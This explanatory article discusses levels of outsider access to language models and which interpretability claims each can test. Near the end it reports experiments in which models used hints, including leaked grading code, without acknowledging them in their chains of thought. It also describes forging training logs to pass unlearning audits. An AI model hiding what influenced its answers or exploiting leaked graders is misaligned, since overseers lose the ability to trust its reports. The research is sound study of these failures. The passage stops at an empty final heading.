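# Levels of access to AI models and the interpretability claims each can test

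## The parts of a language model and the levels of access to them

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It does so by multiplying and adding billions of stored numbers, called weights, which an automatic training process sets. Looking at the weights one by one reveals almost nothing about why the model gives one answer rather than another. Interpretability is the field that tries to find out why. Its researchers make claims about the inside of particular models, for example that a model represents some concept or that some small part of it does a recognizable job.

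The evidence available for testing such a claim depends on the model. If a company runs the model on its own servers, researchers may see only the text it returns. With other models, they may have the weights themselves, or the full history of how the weights were produced. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that the choice between a closed and a more open model determines which conclusions a study can support, and that researchers often make this choice without examining it.

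### From a prompt to a reply

Nearly all current language models are transformers or close relatives of them, so an explanation of one transformer applies to most of them. The example here is the 7-billion-weight version of OLMo 2, a model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), given the prompt "The capital of France is". It has 32 layers and a hidden size of 4,096, according to *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026), a study that used the model.

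A tokenizer splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. This prompt would probably become five tokens. The model looks up a vector for each token, here a list of 4,096 numbers, and uses only these vectors from then on.

The vectors pass through the 32 layers in turn. Inside a layer, a step called attention moves information from earlier positions to later ones, so that the vector at "is" can pick up something from "capital" and "France". A small network then processes the vector at each position separately. Both steps add their result to the vector that came in, so the old content stays in place. Leaving out some rescaling, and writing h for the vector at one position:

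h ← h + attention(h and the vectors before it)

h ← h + network(h)

Activations are the numbers that the model computes as it processes an input. Unlike the weights, which stay the same for every prompt, activations are computed anew for each input. Five tokens passing through 32 layers produce 5 × 32 × 4,096 = 655,360 activations, even counting only the vector that each layer outputs.

From the vector at the last position, after the last layer, the model computes a score for every entry in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

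pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose the vocabulary had three entries, "Paris", "a" and "Lyon", with logits 5, 3 and 1. The exponentials are 148.4, 20.1 and 2.7, and the probabilities are 86.7, 11.7 and 1.6 percent. Adding ten to all three logits would not change the probabilities, because only the differences between logits matter. Some services return log-probabilities, which are the logits shifted by a common amount.

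The program now picks one token. Most systems draw it at random according to the probabilities, often after dividing the logits by a number called the temperature, though a program can also always take the most likely token. In the toy example, a temperature of 0.5 would raise the probability of "Paris" to about 98 percent. The program appends the chosen token to the prompt and runs the model again for the next one. A person at a chat window sees only "Paris", not the runner-up tokens, their probabilities or the 655,360 activations.

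In a commercial product, the developer may also put components that users do not see between the user and the model, such as a system prompt, filters, web search or a reasoning stage. Michaelov and colleagues call the result a credit assignment problem, because an outsider cannot tell which part of the product a given behavior comes from. A reply is therefore evidence about the product as a whole and only indirectly about the language model inside it.

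### How training sets the weights

Before training, the weights are random and the predictions useless. Training runs real text through the model and compares its prediction at each position with the token that came next. The loss measures how far off the prediction was. For one position, it is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. In the toy example, the loss is 0.14 if the next token is "Paris" and 2.14 if it is "a".

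The gradient is a list of slopes, one per weight, and each slope gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. The calculation starts at the logits, where the slopes take a simple form: the token's probability, minus 1 for the correct token. With "Paris" correct they are −0.133 for "Paris", 0.117 for "a" and 0.016 for "Lyon". The chain rule of calculus carries them back through all the layers. Each weight then takes a small step against its own slope, with η, the learning rate, fixing the size of the step:

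w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Real training programs average the slopes over a batch of texts and smooth them over recent steps, but the principle is the same. Each update starts from the weights that earlier updates produced, so the final model depends on the order of the texts as well as the texts themselves.

Engineers save a copy of the weights every so often, partly as insurance against crashes. Such a copy is a checkpoint.

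*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the stages of a full training run in unusual detail. Ai2 first pretrained its Olmo 3 models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, mostly web pages and other material that people had written for their own purposes. In the next stage, called "midtraining", it trained them on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering. It then trained them on long documents, using 50 billion tokens for the 7-billion-weight model and 100 billion for the 32-billion-weight one. At this point each model is a base model, which is good at continuing text but not at acting as an assistant.

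Post-training turns the pretrained model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on example answers. In preference tuning, it trains on pairs of answers, one better than the other. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers and receives rewards for good ones, such as those with arithmetic that a program can check and confirm. These methods all change the same weights that pretraining set, so a feature of the finished model may come from any stage of training.

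### Four kinds of claim

The France prompt can supply an invented example for each kind of claim that interpretability researchers make.

A claim about a *feature* describes a pattern in the activations, usually a direction in the space of vectors: "At layer 12, one direction represents the country under discussion." A claim about a *circuit* describes components that carry out a computation together: "Two parts of the attention step in layers 14 and 17 bring the country to the last position, and the network in layer 20 converts it into a capital." A claim about *development* describes when and how features or circuits formed: "This circuit appeared within a short stretch of pretraining, around the fifty-billionth token." A claim about *data attribution* traces behavior to training examples: "Encyclopedia articles contributed more to the answer 'Paris' than travel sites did."

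Features and circuits are properties of the finished model. Development and data attribution concern its training history, which nobody can read directly from the final weights.

### Four levels of access

An outsider's level of access depends on what they can observe and what they can change. Both matter because a pattern observed in the activations may have no effect on the model's answer. Researchers usually test this with an intervention, in which they change the pattern and check whether the answer also changes.

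| Level | The outsider can observe | The outsider can change |
|---|---|---|
| Text-only access | Text replies | The input |
| Logit access | Text replies, and scores or probabilities for possible next tokens | The input |
| Weight access | The finished weights, every activation on any input, any gradient | The input, the activations and the weights, including by further training |
| Full-run access | All of the above, plus checkpoints, training data in order, training code and settings | The same things, at any checkpoint |

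Text-only access is often called black-box access, and weight access is often called white-box access. Logit access varies considerably. A service may return the probability of each token in its reply, the probabilities of the few most likely alternatives, or the probabilities of every token in the vocabulary.

Retraining is separate from the four levels because it requires a great deal of computing power as well as everything in the last row of the table. It means running training again with a chosen change, such as leaving out the encyclopedia articles, and comparing the new model with the original. Ettinger and colleagues put the time from the start of training to the evaluation of Olmo 3 Think 32B at about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 H100 processors. At two dollars per processor-hour, that is $2.75 million for one run of a recipe that already worked. Few university groups could pay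 that once, let alone for a series of variations. The team also released smaller samples of its data, with 150 billion tokens for pretraining and 10 billion for midtraining, so that people with less hardware can run smaller experiments. *Project Greenhouse* (2026), a report on building open search systems, argues that researchers need to be able to modify the data and run controlled comparisons, not just reproduce one checkpoint.

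### Why the levels do not form a ladder

Each of the four levels in the table includes the one listed above it, but actual arrangements often grant part of a high level of access without the lower levels.

Fine-tuning services let customers change a model's weights, which logit access does not permit, without seeing any weights, activations or gradients. The customer uploads training examples, the developer runs the updates on its own machines, and the customer can then query the altered model. OpenAI has offered this for GPT-3.5. Such access may be very useful for finding out whether a model has a dormant capability, but it does little to show where in the model that capability sits.

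Remote research tools let researchers read a model's internal states without having the weights on their own computers. The National Deep Inference Fabric in the United States and its European counterpart, eDIF, host open-weight models for this purpose and are free to use, as Michaelov and colleagues report. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar arrangement for closed models, called "de facto white-box" access. The auditor can run any procedure on the model through an interface but cannot copy its parameters. For most tests of features and circuits, this should be as good as holding the weights, as long as the interface does allow any procedure and the host keeps it running.

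Weights can leak even if they stay on the developer's servers. Casper and colleagues point out that sharing a small subset of the weights is probably harmless, but sharing certain products of weights and activations might let a recipient reconstruct the parameters. They also discuss a design in which auditors write tests while working freely with a mock model and mock data, then submit the finished tests to run on the real model and data.

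A developer can also share data without sharing the model. A court hearing a copyright case, for example, might order a developer to disclose its training data without asking for the weights. The court would then have part of what full-run access includes but would be unable to send the model a prompt. Casper and colleagues mention copyright as one reason auditors may need to see data.

Some releases are open at only one end of the training process. Ai2's Tülu 3 comes with its post-training data, code and recipes, but it starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models, and *Project Greenhouse* does not count a model built on that kind of base model as fully open. An outsider could rerun Tülu 3's post-training with a change, but could not do the same with its pretraining.

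### Where other authors draw the lines

The terms "black-box", "grey-box" and "white-box" come from security and software testing. Casper and colleagues define black-box access as the ability to design inputs and analyze outputs, and white-box access as full access to the system, including its weights, activations and gradients, and the ability to fine-tune it. Grey-box access covers the wide range between them, where the outsider gets some internal information, such as sampling probabilities or the activations of inner neurons. They also define "outside-the-box" access, which covers material other than the model itself, including documentation, source code, settings, training data, deployment details and the findings of the developer's own tests.

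Their scheme differs most from the four levels above in this last category, which Casper and colleagues treat as separate from the other kinds of access. In their summary of techniques, outside-the-box access permits evaluations of data and method but nothing that needs a model, while white-box access permits everything that needs a model but no evaluation of data. Full-run access combines the two, since testing a claim about how data shaped a model requires both. It leaves out much of what they include in outside-the-box access, such as deployment details and internal test reports, because these are useful for auditing a company's conduct but of little help in finding out what a direction in layer 12 represents.

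*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) builds on this work for the narrower purpose of finding out before release whether a model could help with harms such as cyberattacks. It keeps the three boxes for access to the model, treats information and time as separate dimensions, and combines model access, information and time into access levels. AL1 combines black-box access with minimal information, AL2 grey-box access with substantial information, and AL3 white-box access with comprehensive information. The evaluator gets at least 20 business days at AL1 and AL2 and longer at AL3. The paper matches the levels to three standards in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which asks for "appropriate" access without specifying what that is.

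A further paper of the same month, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, has a glossary that sorts some items differently again. The items on which the schemes diverge most are these:

| Item | Four levels | Casper and colleagues | Charnock and colleagues | Brundage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on one's own data | Weight access | White-box or de facto white-box | Grey-box | No box given |
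| Activations | Weight access | Grey-box if limited, white-box if full | Grey-box to observe, white-box to view and change | White-box |
| Model's written reasoning steps | Text-only access, where a service shows them | No box given | Black-box | Grey-box |
| Checkpoints | Full-run access | Older weights count as outside-the-box | Black-box, for querying | No box given |
| Training data | Full-run access | Outside-the-box | Separate dimension | White-box |

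Stephen Casper co-wrote all three papers, but they draw the lines between access levels in different places. Much of the difference comes from their purposes. Charnock and colleagues classify sampling replies from several checkpoints as black-box access because the evaluator still sees only text. This is consistent, and sensible for capability tests, but someone studying a model's development would get only a series of transcripts and could not see which circuit formed when. Charnock and colleagues also classify fine-tuning with one's own data as grey-box access and fine-tuning with one's own loss function, which determines what the updates optimize, as white-box access.

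Even AL3 does not give full-run access. It includes a detailed breakdown of what the training datasets contain and how the developer curated them, and the fullest category of disclosure adds controlled querying of the datasets. AL3 does not include a copy of the data in training order, so an evaluator with that level of access could not retrain the model.

Because of these disagreements, when a company announces that outsiders had grey-box access, a reader cannot tell whether they saw log-probabilities, activations, or only the model's written reasoning. Even Casper and colleagues use the term inconsistently. Their definition of grey-box access allows for inner activations, but their list of techniques rules out mechanistic interpretability, the study of internal mechanisms, at that level. This is because they take sampling probabilities as the typical grey-box case. Asking exactly what the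 outsiders could observe and change is safer than relying on the label.

### Where current models sit

The leading commercial models, among them ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, offer outsiders text-only access with occasional pieces of logit access. Some programming interfaces return the probabilities of the tokens in a reply. Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed model since GPT-3 and Jurassic-1, both from the early 2020s, that gives the full distribution or the probability of a token that the user picks, and of none that shows its internal states. Nor do OpenAI and Anthropic disclose the data and techniques behind their models, as Reuters' *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* noted in September 2026. (Developers sometimes show selected assessors more than the public gets.)

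Open-weight models give access to their weights. Michaelov and colleagues define an open-weight release as one that includes the complete weights, the tokenizer, an account of the architecture and enough code to run the model on any input. Reuters describes some Chinese developers as working this way, offering downloadable models but limited insight into how they built them. The American Conservative's *Zuckerberg Unveils AI Manifesto, Calls for Openness, Swipes at Rivals* calls Muse Glimmer, which Meta introduced in August 2026, "open-source" and says that it can run on a laptop. A model on a user's own laptop includes its weights, but the "open-source" label doesn't guarantee that the training data was released too, and that data is what matters most for testing claims about the model's development or data.

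Weight access can also be incomplete. Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B is open-weight, but Ettinger and colleagues note that its base model is not available. Outsiders can therefore examine the finished model in every detail but cannot compare it with the version before post-training.

The public has full-run access only to fully open models. Pythia, a family of models from 2023, came with weights, data, training code and checkpoints, and researchers still use it to study how models develop. Ai2 announced the OLMo project in the same year. OLMo 2 7B has public checkpoints from one billion tokens into pretraining up to about four trillion, at the end of its main stage. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* uses ten of them to follow changes over the run.

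Olmo 3, from November 2025, is the most thoroughly documented of the series. Ettinger and colleagues list the intermediate checkpoints, the tokens used for base training, the larger pools the team drew them from (9 trillion tokens for pretraining), the post-training datasets, the code for processing data and for training, and the training logs. In its announcement, *Olmo 3*, Ai2 promises full traceability back to the training data. Olmo 3's successor, Olmo Hybrid, which Ai2 (2026) introduced in its March newsletter, mixes attention with recurrent layers, which carry information forward in a running summary. A claim about attention circuits in an ordinary transformer may therefore not hold for Olmo Hybrid. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, dated 30 November 2026, adds five base models for people with modest computing power, with intermediate checkpoints and training code. These models have 275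 million to 2.7 billion parameters, small enough for retraining to become affordable.

*Answering in the User's Variety* (2026), a study of post-training, used OLMo checkpoints downloaded in late September and early October 2026. The checkpoints came from successive stages of training, from the base model through fine-tuning and preference tuning to the final version, and none required permission to download.

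Small size is a weaker objection to fully open models than it used to be. In September 2026 the Abu Dhabi institute IFM released K2 Horizon, a set of six models of up to 375 billion parameters. According to Reuters, the release includes weights, training data, code, methods and intermediate checkpoints. But fully open models can still be trained at a much smaller scale than other models. According to the comparison in *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), the 7-billion-parameter Olmo models were trained on 6 trillion tokens, compared with 36 trillion for Qwen 3 8B, and used less than a sixth of the computation.

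Different teams use "fully open" to mean different things. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) presents a 16-billion-parameter model with 2.8 billion parameters active per token, and promises training code, settings, data mixtures and checkpoints from every major stage. One checkpoint per stage is enough to see what preference tuning changed, but not to tell when a circuit formed within pretraining. "Data mixtures" might mean either the documents in training order or a recipe of sources and proportions. Only the ordered documents would let anyone replay the run, so an investigator has to check the repository to see which it contains.

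## When a level of access is enough to test a claim

Access to a model helps to test a claim only if the investigator would observe something different were the claim false. This gives a criterion:

*A level of access cannot settle a claim if two possible models, with their training histories, would look identical at that level and yet differ on the claim.*

Two models "look identical" if no experiment that the level permits, including interventions, can distinguish them. When replies are random, this means the two models give every reply with the same probability. "Possible" means consistent with whatever the investigator already knows, such as a published architecture. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the available observations can determine it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that many interpretability findings are fragile because what the researchers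 were looking for was not identifiable.

### Two networks that compute the same function

The function relu(x), a common building block of neural networks, returns x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. Here are two very small networks that use it:

A(x) = relu(x) + relu(−x)

B(x) = 2·relu(x) − x

Network A has two hidden units. Network B has one, plus a direct connection that carries −x from the input to the output.

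| Input | Units in A | Output of A | Unit in B | Output of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 and 0 | 3 + 0 = 3 | 3 | 6 − 3 = 3 |
| −2 | 0 and 2 | 0 + 2 = 2 | 0 | 0 + 2 = 2 |

Networks A and B both return |x|, the size of x without its sign, for every input x. The claim "this network has a unit that responds to negative inputs" is true of A and false of B, but no number of queries can test it because the two networks' outputs are identical. Logit access would not help either, since these outputs are already the raw scores.

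With weight access, the investigator can tell A from B by feeding in −2 and looking at the units. The investigator can also intervene by holding the relu(x) unit at zero and feeding in 3, in which case A returns 0 and B returns −3.

Background knowledge can sometimes substitute for access. Suppose the developer had disclosed that the network has no direct connection from input to output. If every unit were inactive for negative inputs, the output would then be constant there, but |x| rises as x falls below zero. So some unit must respond to negative inputs, and the network's behavior plus the disclosed fact would be enough to settle the claim.

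Grillo and Montúfar (2026) prove in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* that if the input and every hidden layer of a ReLU network have a width of at least two, there is a whole region of weight settings that the network's function determines completely, apart from reordering the units or rescaling the weights on either side of them. Behavior can therefore determine what is inside a network, even though it does not for A and B. The theorem does not cover the |x| networks because they have a single input.

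The theorem offers little practical help with language models, though. It assumes that the investigator knows the architecture and the output for every possible input, and it does not cover transformers. Grillo and Montúfar also show that some networks with no removable units still have several sets of weights that compute the same function.

### Two training histories that end in the same weights

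Weight access also can't test some claims about training, because different training data can produce the same weights. For example, suppose a model has a single weight w and a loss of ½(w − y)², where y is the number in a training example. The gradient for one example is w − y. One developer trains on batches that contain the examples 1 and 3, and another on batches that contain 2 and 2. The average gradient is w − 2 for both. Starting from w = 0 with a learning rate of 0.5, both models' weights move to 1, then 1.5, then 1.75.

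The claim "this model trained on example 3" is true of only one of the two models, but they have the same final weights and the same checkpoints. Testing the claim therefore requires a record of the training data.

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, considered a company that must remove someone's data from a model but wants to avoid retraining it. The company searches for batches without that data that produce almost the same updates, and records them in its training log instead. The checkpoints stay the same, and the log passes an inspection that replays each step and tolerates small numerical differences. They found that this method works on standard models and datasets, and concluded that no sequence of checkpoints can by itself prove that a model never used a particular piece of data.

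It is less clear how easily a company could forge training batches without being caught. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) cites earlier work that found exact forgery unrealistic, because tiny rounding errors grow during training. It also cites results in which simple forged batches usually left larger errors than ordinary hardware noise, so replaying the training with a strict enough error limit might catch them.

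With full-run access, an investigator can use the ordered data to distinguish the two histories, provided the record is genuine. Investigators can measure a unit's activation themselves, but to rely on a data log they must either trust whoever kept it or replay the run.

### Evidence that shifts the odds

The criterion is strict, and most real evidence neither settles a claim nor leaves it untouched. A weaker version uses Bayes' rule:

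odds after = odds before × P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if the claim is false)

Suppose an investigator puts the odds that a model has some feature at 1 to 4. A pattern of replies would appear 60 percent of the time if the feature were there and 20 percent of the time if it weren't. Seeing the pattern multiplies the odds by the ratio of these probabilities, which is 3, and raises them to 3 to 4, or about 43 percent. A second, independent observation of the same strength would bring the probability to about 69 percent. Ten rewordings of one prompt don't count as ten independent observations. For networks A and B, the ratio is exactly 1 for every query, so querying them never changes the odds.

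Having a model's weights does not guarantee that a test will give strong evidence for a claim. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes an experiment in which researchers trained simple classifiers to read, from the activations of the language model BERT, whether a film review was positive or negative. Classifiers on every layer did better than guessing. But when the researchers repeated the procedure on 100 copies of BERT with random weights, no layer of the real model was statistically distinguishable from the random ones. Beating chance was therefore poor evidence that training had taught BERT to represent sentiment.

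### Finding, testing and repeating

People often say that an interpretability team "showed" something when the team may have done any of three things, and each needs different access.

*Finding* a claim means coming up with it. Odd replies in a chat window may be enough to suggest that a model uses different mechanisms for two kinds of question. *Testing* a claim means making an observation that would probably have come out differently if the claim were false. *Repeating* a test means that other people can run it again on the same model and see whether they get the same result.

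A developer's staff can make and test a claim about the activations of a closed model, but readers of their paper can usually only check the reasoning. Outsiders with text-only access can sometimes test part of such a claim. If the staff's account of a mechanism predicts a strange reply to a rare kind of prompt, outsiders can try the prompt. The more surprising the reply would otherwise have been, the more a correct prediction supports the account.

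Repeating a test on a feature requires only the same weights and inputs. Retraining the model would instead test whether the feature forms again in a new run. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) ranks forms of access by how close they bring an auditor to reproducing a system from scratch, leaving cost aside. That ordering is reasonable, but an auditor can repeat a test without being able to reproduce the system. For audits, Casper and colleagues ask examiners to disclose their access and methods, since readers cannot interpret the results without knowing both.

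### Existence, generality and absence

The access needed to test a claim also depends on how general the claim is. One example can prove that something exists. If a chatbot produces a correct proof of a theorem, some system can produce that proof, however it works internally. It is harder to show that a mechanism exists, as network A's second unit illustrates, but one well-tested case is enough once the investigator can examine the model's internals.

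Testing a general claim, such as "models trained this way form this circuit", requires more than one model. Access to the weights of a single model provides only one case, and the circuit might have formed because of a chance event early in training. Finding the circuit in several models trained the same way from different random starting weights would be much better evidence.

The strength of a claim that a property is absent depends on how good the search for it was. If a search would find a hidden property nine times out of ten, a clean result is ten times as likely when the property is absent as when it is present. If the search would succeed only one time in ten, a clean result is only about 1.1 times as likely, which is almost no evidence of absence. Investigators rarely know how often their search would succeed.

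### The framework of Michaelov and colleagues

Michaelov and colleagues offer the most direct attempt to match research goals to access. For them, a closed model is a system that takes in text, processes it by a hidden procedure and returns text. Their verdicts, slightly reworded, are these:

| Goal | Is a closed model sufficient? | Is an open-weight model sufficient? |
|---|---|---|
| Proof that something is possible | Yes | Yes |
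| Generating solutions that people can verify | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluating what a model does | Only in principle, after mitigating the versioning problem | Yes |
| Comparing models | Only in principle, after mitigating versioning and credit assignment | Yes |
| Interpretability from behavior | Only in principle, after mitigating versioning, credit assignment and information restriction | Yes |
| Interpretability from mechanisms | No | Sometimes; may also need data or training code |

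The table lists two problems besides the credit assignment problem described earlier. The versioning problem is that a provider may change or withdraw the model behind a name. Information restriction means the interface does not provide information the research needs, such as the probability of a word the model did not choose.

The "No" in the last row follows almost directly from the definition, because research on internal states requires access to them, and a closed model in this sense provides none. The |x| networks suggest that better prompting won't solve this problem in general. The "No" depends on the interface, not on who owns the model, so an auditor with "de facto white-box" access would not face this barrier, even if the public could only chat with the model.

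A model's text output can still provide some evidence about its mechanisms. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) report in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* that GPT-3 correctly totaled 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in three out of three trials. When asked about 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered 10 instead of 9 in all three trials. These results are evidence against the claim that GPT-3 added numbers by a single procedure that was unaffected by the objects being counted.

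Still, six replies are not many, and they don't show where the error arose. GPT-3 might have had separate procedures for stationery and birds, or a single procedure that received a wrong number for the birds. A model's text can be evidence against a mechanistic claim that has consequences for behavior, but it is much less useful for deciding among the mechanisms that remain.

The "sometimes" in the other column covers a wide range of cases. Michaelov and colleagues count research on the effects of training data as interpretability, and note that it often needs some combination of data, checkpoints and gradients. Weights provide the right kind of evidence for claims about features and circuits, but often not for claims about development and data attribution, because different training histories can lead to the same weights. A table with a separate column for full-run access would have made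 this clearer.

### Whether simplicity can break the tie

An outsider can't establish whether a model contains network A or B by working out which is simpler, although scientists often prefer the simpler of two theories that fit the evidence equally well. Even if everyone agreed on a measure of simplicity, the model might still contain the more complex network. It is also unclear which network is simpler. B has fewer units and, counting each connection, three weights to A's four, but A treats positive and negative inputs alike and needs no special connection, so a person writing the function by hand might well prefer it.

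In Bayes' rule, a preference for simpler hypotheses belongs in the prior odds. That preference is justified if training tends to produce simple mechanisms, but researchers have to establish this by examining the internals of trained models.

Preferring the simplest explanation also doesn't help when the candidates are equally simple. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a system in which an input X, either 0 or 1, is copied to two nodes, A and B, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. If a researcher disables one node, the other reproduces the behavior alone. "The circuit is A" and "the circuit is B" therefore fit equally well, and no preference that treats the two nodes alike can choose between them. A further experiment shows that both pathways are real. With X at 0, forcing either node to 1 changes the output to 1.

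Trained networks can have the same problem. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) enumerated candidate explanations in networks small enough to search and could not single one out by simplicity or sparsity. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports rival circuits in real models, more often when the model's confidence in its answer is low.

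### The view that only behavior matters

Another objection is that none of this matters, because people use models for their outputs. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) makes a good case for this in one area. It describes an image model that produced infringing images of SpongeBob, even though its makers had carefully limited its training data to openly licensed pictures that did not include him. Proving what was in the training data would not help the copyright holder. If the worry is about what a model produces, the claim to test is about its outputs.

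Méloux and colleagues discuss a milder form of the view, in which several incompatible explanations are all acceptable as long as each lets people predict and control the model. But controlling a model involves changing it, and models that behave identically may respond differently to the same change. For example, if the connection from the relu(x) unit to the output is halved in both |x| networks, then for an input of 3, A returns 1.5 and B returns 0.

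Kumar and colleagues compared two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each takes the position of a pixel and returns its color. The first came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by picking the ones they liked over many generations. The researchers trained the second, which had the same layout, to copy that picture starting from new random weights, and the result looked identical. When they varied single weights in the bred network, the mouth opened or an eye winked, while the same kind of change in the trained network produced meaningless distortions.

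The researchers chose which variations to display, although they aimed to show both networks at their best and published the full set. A network that draws one skull is very different from a language model, and the experiment doesn't establish that large models have the same internal disorder. It does show that networks with the same outputs can respond differently when modified, which is relevant to language models because developers constantly modify them through fine-tuning.

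Kumar and colleagues could see everything a network did by looking at the one picture of a skull it produced, but nobody can read a language model's reply to every possible prompt. Someone who cares only about behavior still has to predict replies that no one has seen, and knowing the mechanism may help. The objection is most convincing for a model that nobody will modify, on the kinds of input that people have already tested.

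## What text output alone can show

Text replies can prove that a capability exists. Michaelov and colleagues apply the same reasoning to harms, since a single deceptive reply shows that a product can produce deceptive text. Replies can also rule out a proposed mechanism inside the model if that mechanism would have produced different replies.

### A test of whether a model looks up sums

Adding small numbers can't test the claim that a model adds by recalling sums it saw in training. There are only 10,000 ways to add two numbers from 0 to 99, and the training text may well contain most of them, so recall and calculation both predict correct answers.

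Adding ten-digit numbers is a better test. There are 9 billion such numbers and so 8.1 × 10¹⁹ ordered pairs. Pretraining for Olmo 3 used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Even if every token had been a different ten-digit sum, training would have covered only about one pair in 14 million. If a tester draws 100 pairs at random, the chance that training included even one is below 1 in 100,000. If the model gets 90 of the 100 right, it can't have recalled those sums whole.

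This test doesn't rule out several other mechanisms. The model might have memorized the sums of single digits and a rule for carrying. It might work out the rough size of the total and its last digit separately, then combine them. Or it might retrieve small sums from memory and calculate only large ones. The model's errors could narrow the possibilities a little. A model that omits one carry will be wrong by exactly a power of ten, while a model that retrieves a similar sum would more likely get the first digits right and the last ones wrong.

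Failure on all 100 sums would be weaker evidence, because the model could fail either by relying on recall or by using an addition procedure that doesn't work on long numbers.

### The credit assignment problem

The 90 correct answers might also come from a calculator. Michaelov and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Schick and colleagues in which a system with access to a calculator did better at arithmetic than the language model alone. Someone testing a commercial product may not be able to tell whether it used a tool.

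Hidden system prompts cause the same difficulty. Most chat products put one before the user's message, and small differences in prompts can change a model's behavior considerably. Claude is one of the few products whose developer publishes any part of its system prompt.

Text output also depends on the rule for picking tokens, which providers generally don't disclose. Suppose a model assigns the correct digit a probability of 95 percent at each of the eleven positions in a sum. With the same weights, a program that always picks the most likely token will get every such sum right, while one that draws tokens according to their probabilities will get all eleven digits right only 57 percent of the time (0.95¹¹).

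Michaelov and colleagues currently know of no reliable way to solve the credit assignment problem for closed models. Developers could help by hosting a language model without the surrounding components, as OpenAI did with the original GPT-3, or by letting researchers control all of those components. Some APIs already let users adjust how the program picks tokens, but none offers fully deterministic output. Otherwise, researchers can study the product as a whole without trying to explain why it behaves as it does. With an open-weight model, researchers can run the model without added components such as a calculator.

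### The versioning problem

A second tester who repeats the sums a month later may be testing a different model. OpenAI changes ChatGPT regularly, and it has not always announced the changes or made them for all users at once. Michaelov and colleagues cite a benchmark on recognizing prime numbers, where scores differed by up to 60 percent between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Both GPT-3.5 versions are now unavailable, so outsiders can no longer investigate the difference.

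Changes to a model especially weaken attempts to refute claims about its mechanisms using text output alone. If a developer's account of a mechanism predicts one answer and an outsider gets another, the account may be wrong, or the model may have changed since the developer studied it.

Dated model names help somewhat. OpenAI lists "gpt-5.5-2026-04-23" beside plain "gpt-5.5" for API users. But a date in the name doesn't guarantee that the filters and other components stay the same, or that the model will remain available. OpenAI's list also gave a shutdown date of 10 August 2026 for two models with "chat-latest" in their names. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, describes how users of o3 stopped receiving summaries of its reasoning although the model's name stayed the same. Support attributed this to a change that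 OpenAI had since rolled back, but some users still had the problem afterwards.

Michaelov and colleagues want providers to let users choose an exact model version, keep old versions available for a reasonable period, and assure users of both. They know of no provider that does all this. Researchers can at least report the version they tested and the date, so readers know when they should definitely not expect the same behavior. If the weights are open, researchers can also keep a copy.

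### Asking the model

A model's explanation of how it got an answer is more generated text. A model can learn from textbooks to write a plausible account of addition, however its own circuits add. Claude, for example, has described the schoolbook method of carrying the one after adding in a quite different way itself. Statements of confidence have the same weakness. A model can write that it is 80 percent sure, but Michaelov and colleagues point out that this figure need not match the probability in its output distribution. Researchers can better check such reports by altering activations and then asking the model what it detects, but this requires more than text-only access.

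A *chain of thought*, the reasoning that many models write before the final answer, is a better candidate for evidence than an explanation written afterwards. A model computes each new token from the tokens before it, so the written reasoning can affect the answer. Many researchers go further and treat this reasoning as showing how the model produces its answer. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought, 244 also regarded them as a way to make models interpretable.

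Whether they deserve that trust depends on whether they are *faithful*, meaning that they accurately report what influenced the answer.

### Anthropic's hint experiment

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in 2025 using exam-style multiple-choice questions from two collections, MMLU and GPQA. They asked a model each question with and without a hint pointing to one option. When the model switched to the hinted option, they checked whether its chain of thought acknowledged the hint. The six kinds of hint included a professor's opinion, an earlier answer attributed to the model, and grading code that revealed the expected answer.

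According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that influenced it 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 percent of the time. When reinforcement learning increased a model's use of hints, its reasoning mentioned them less than 2 percent of the time. The unfaithful chains of thought were longer than the faithful ones, so greater length did not indicate faithfulness.

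Like the refutation with sums, this one relies only on the model's behavior. If chains of thought listed everything that influenced an answer, any hint that changed the answer would appear in the reasoning. The experiment shows that chains of thought leave some influences out, but it doesn't show how the hint acted inside the model.

### What later experiments found

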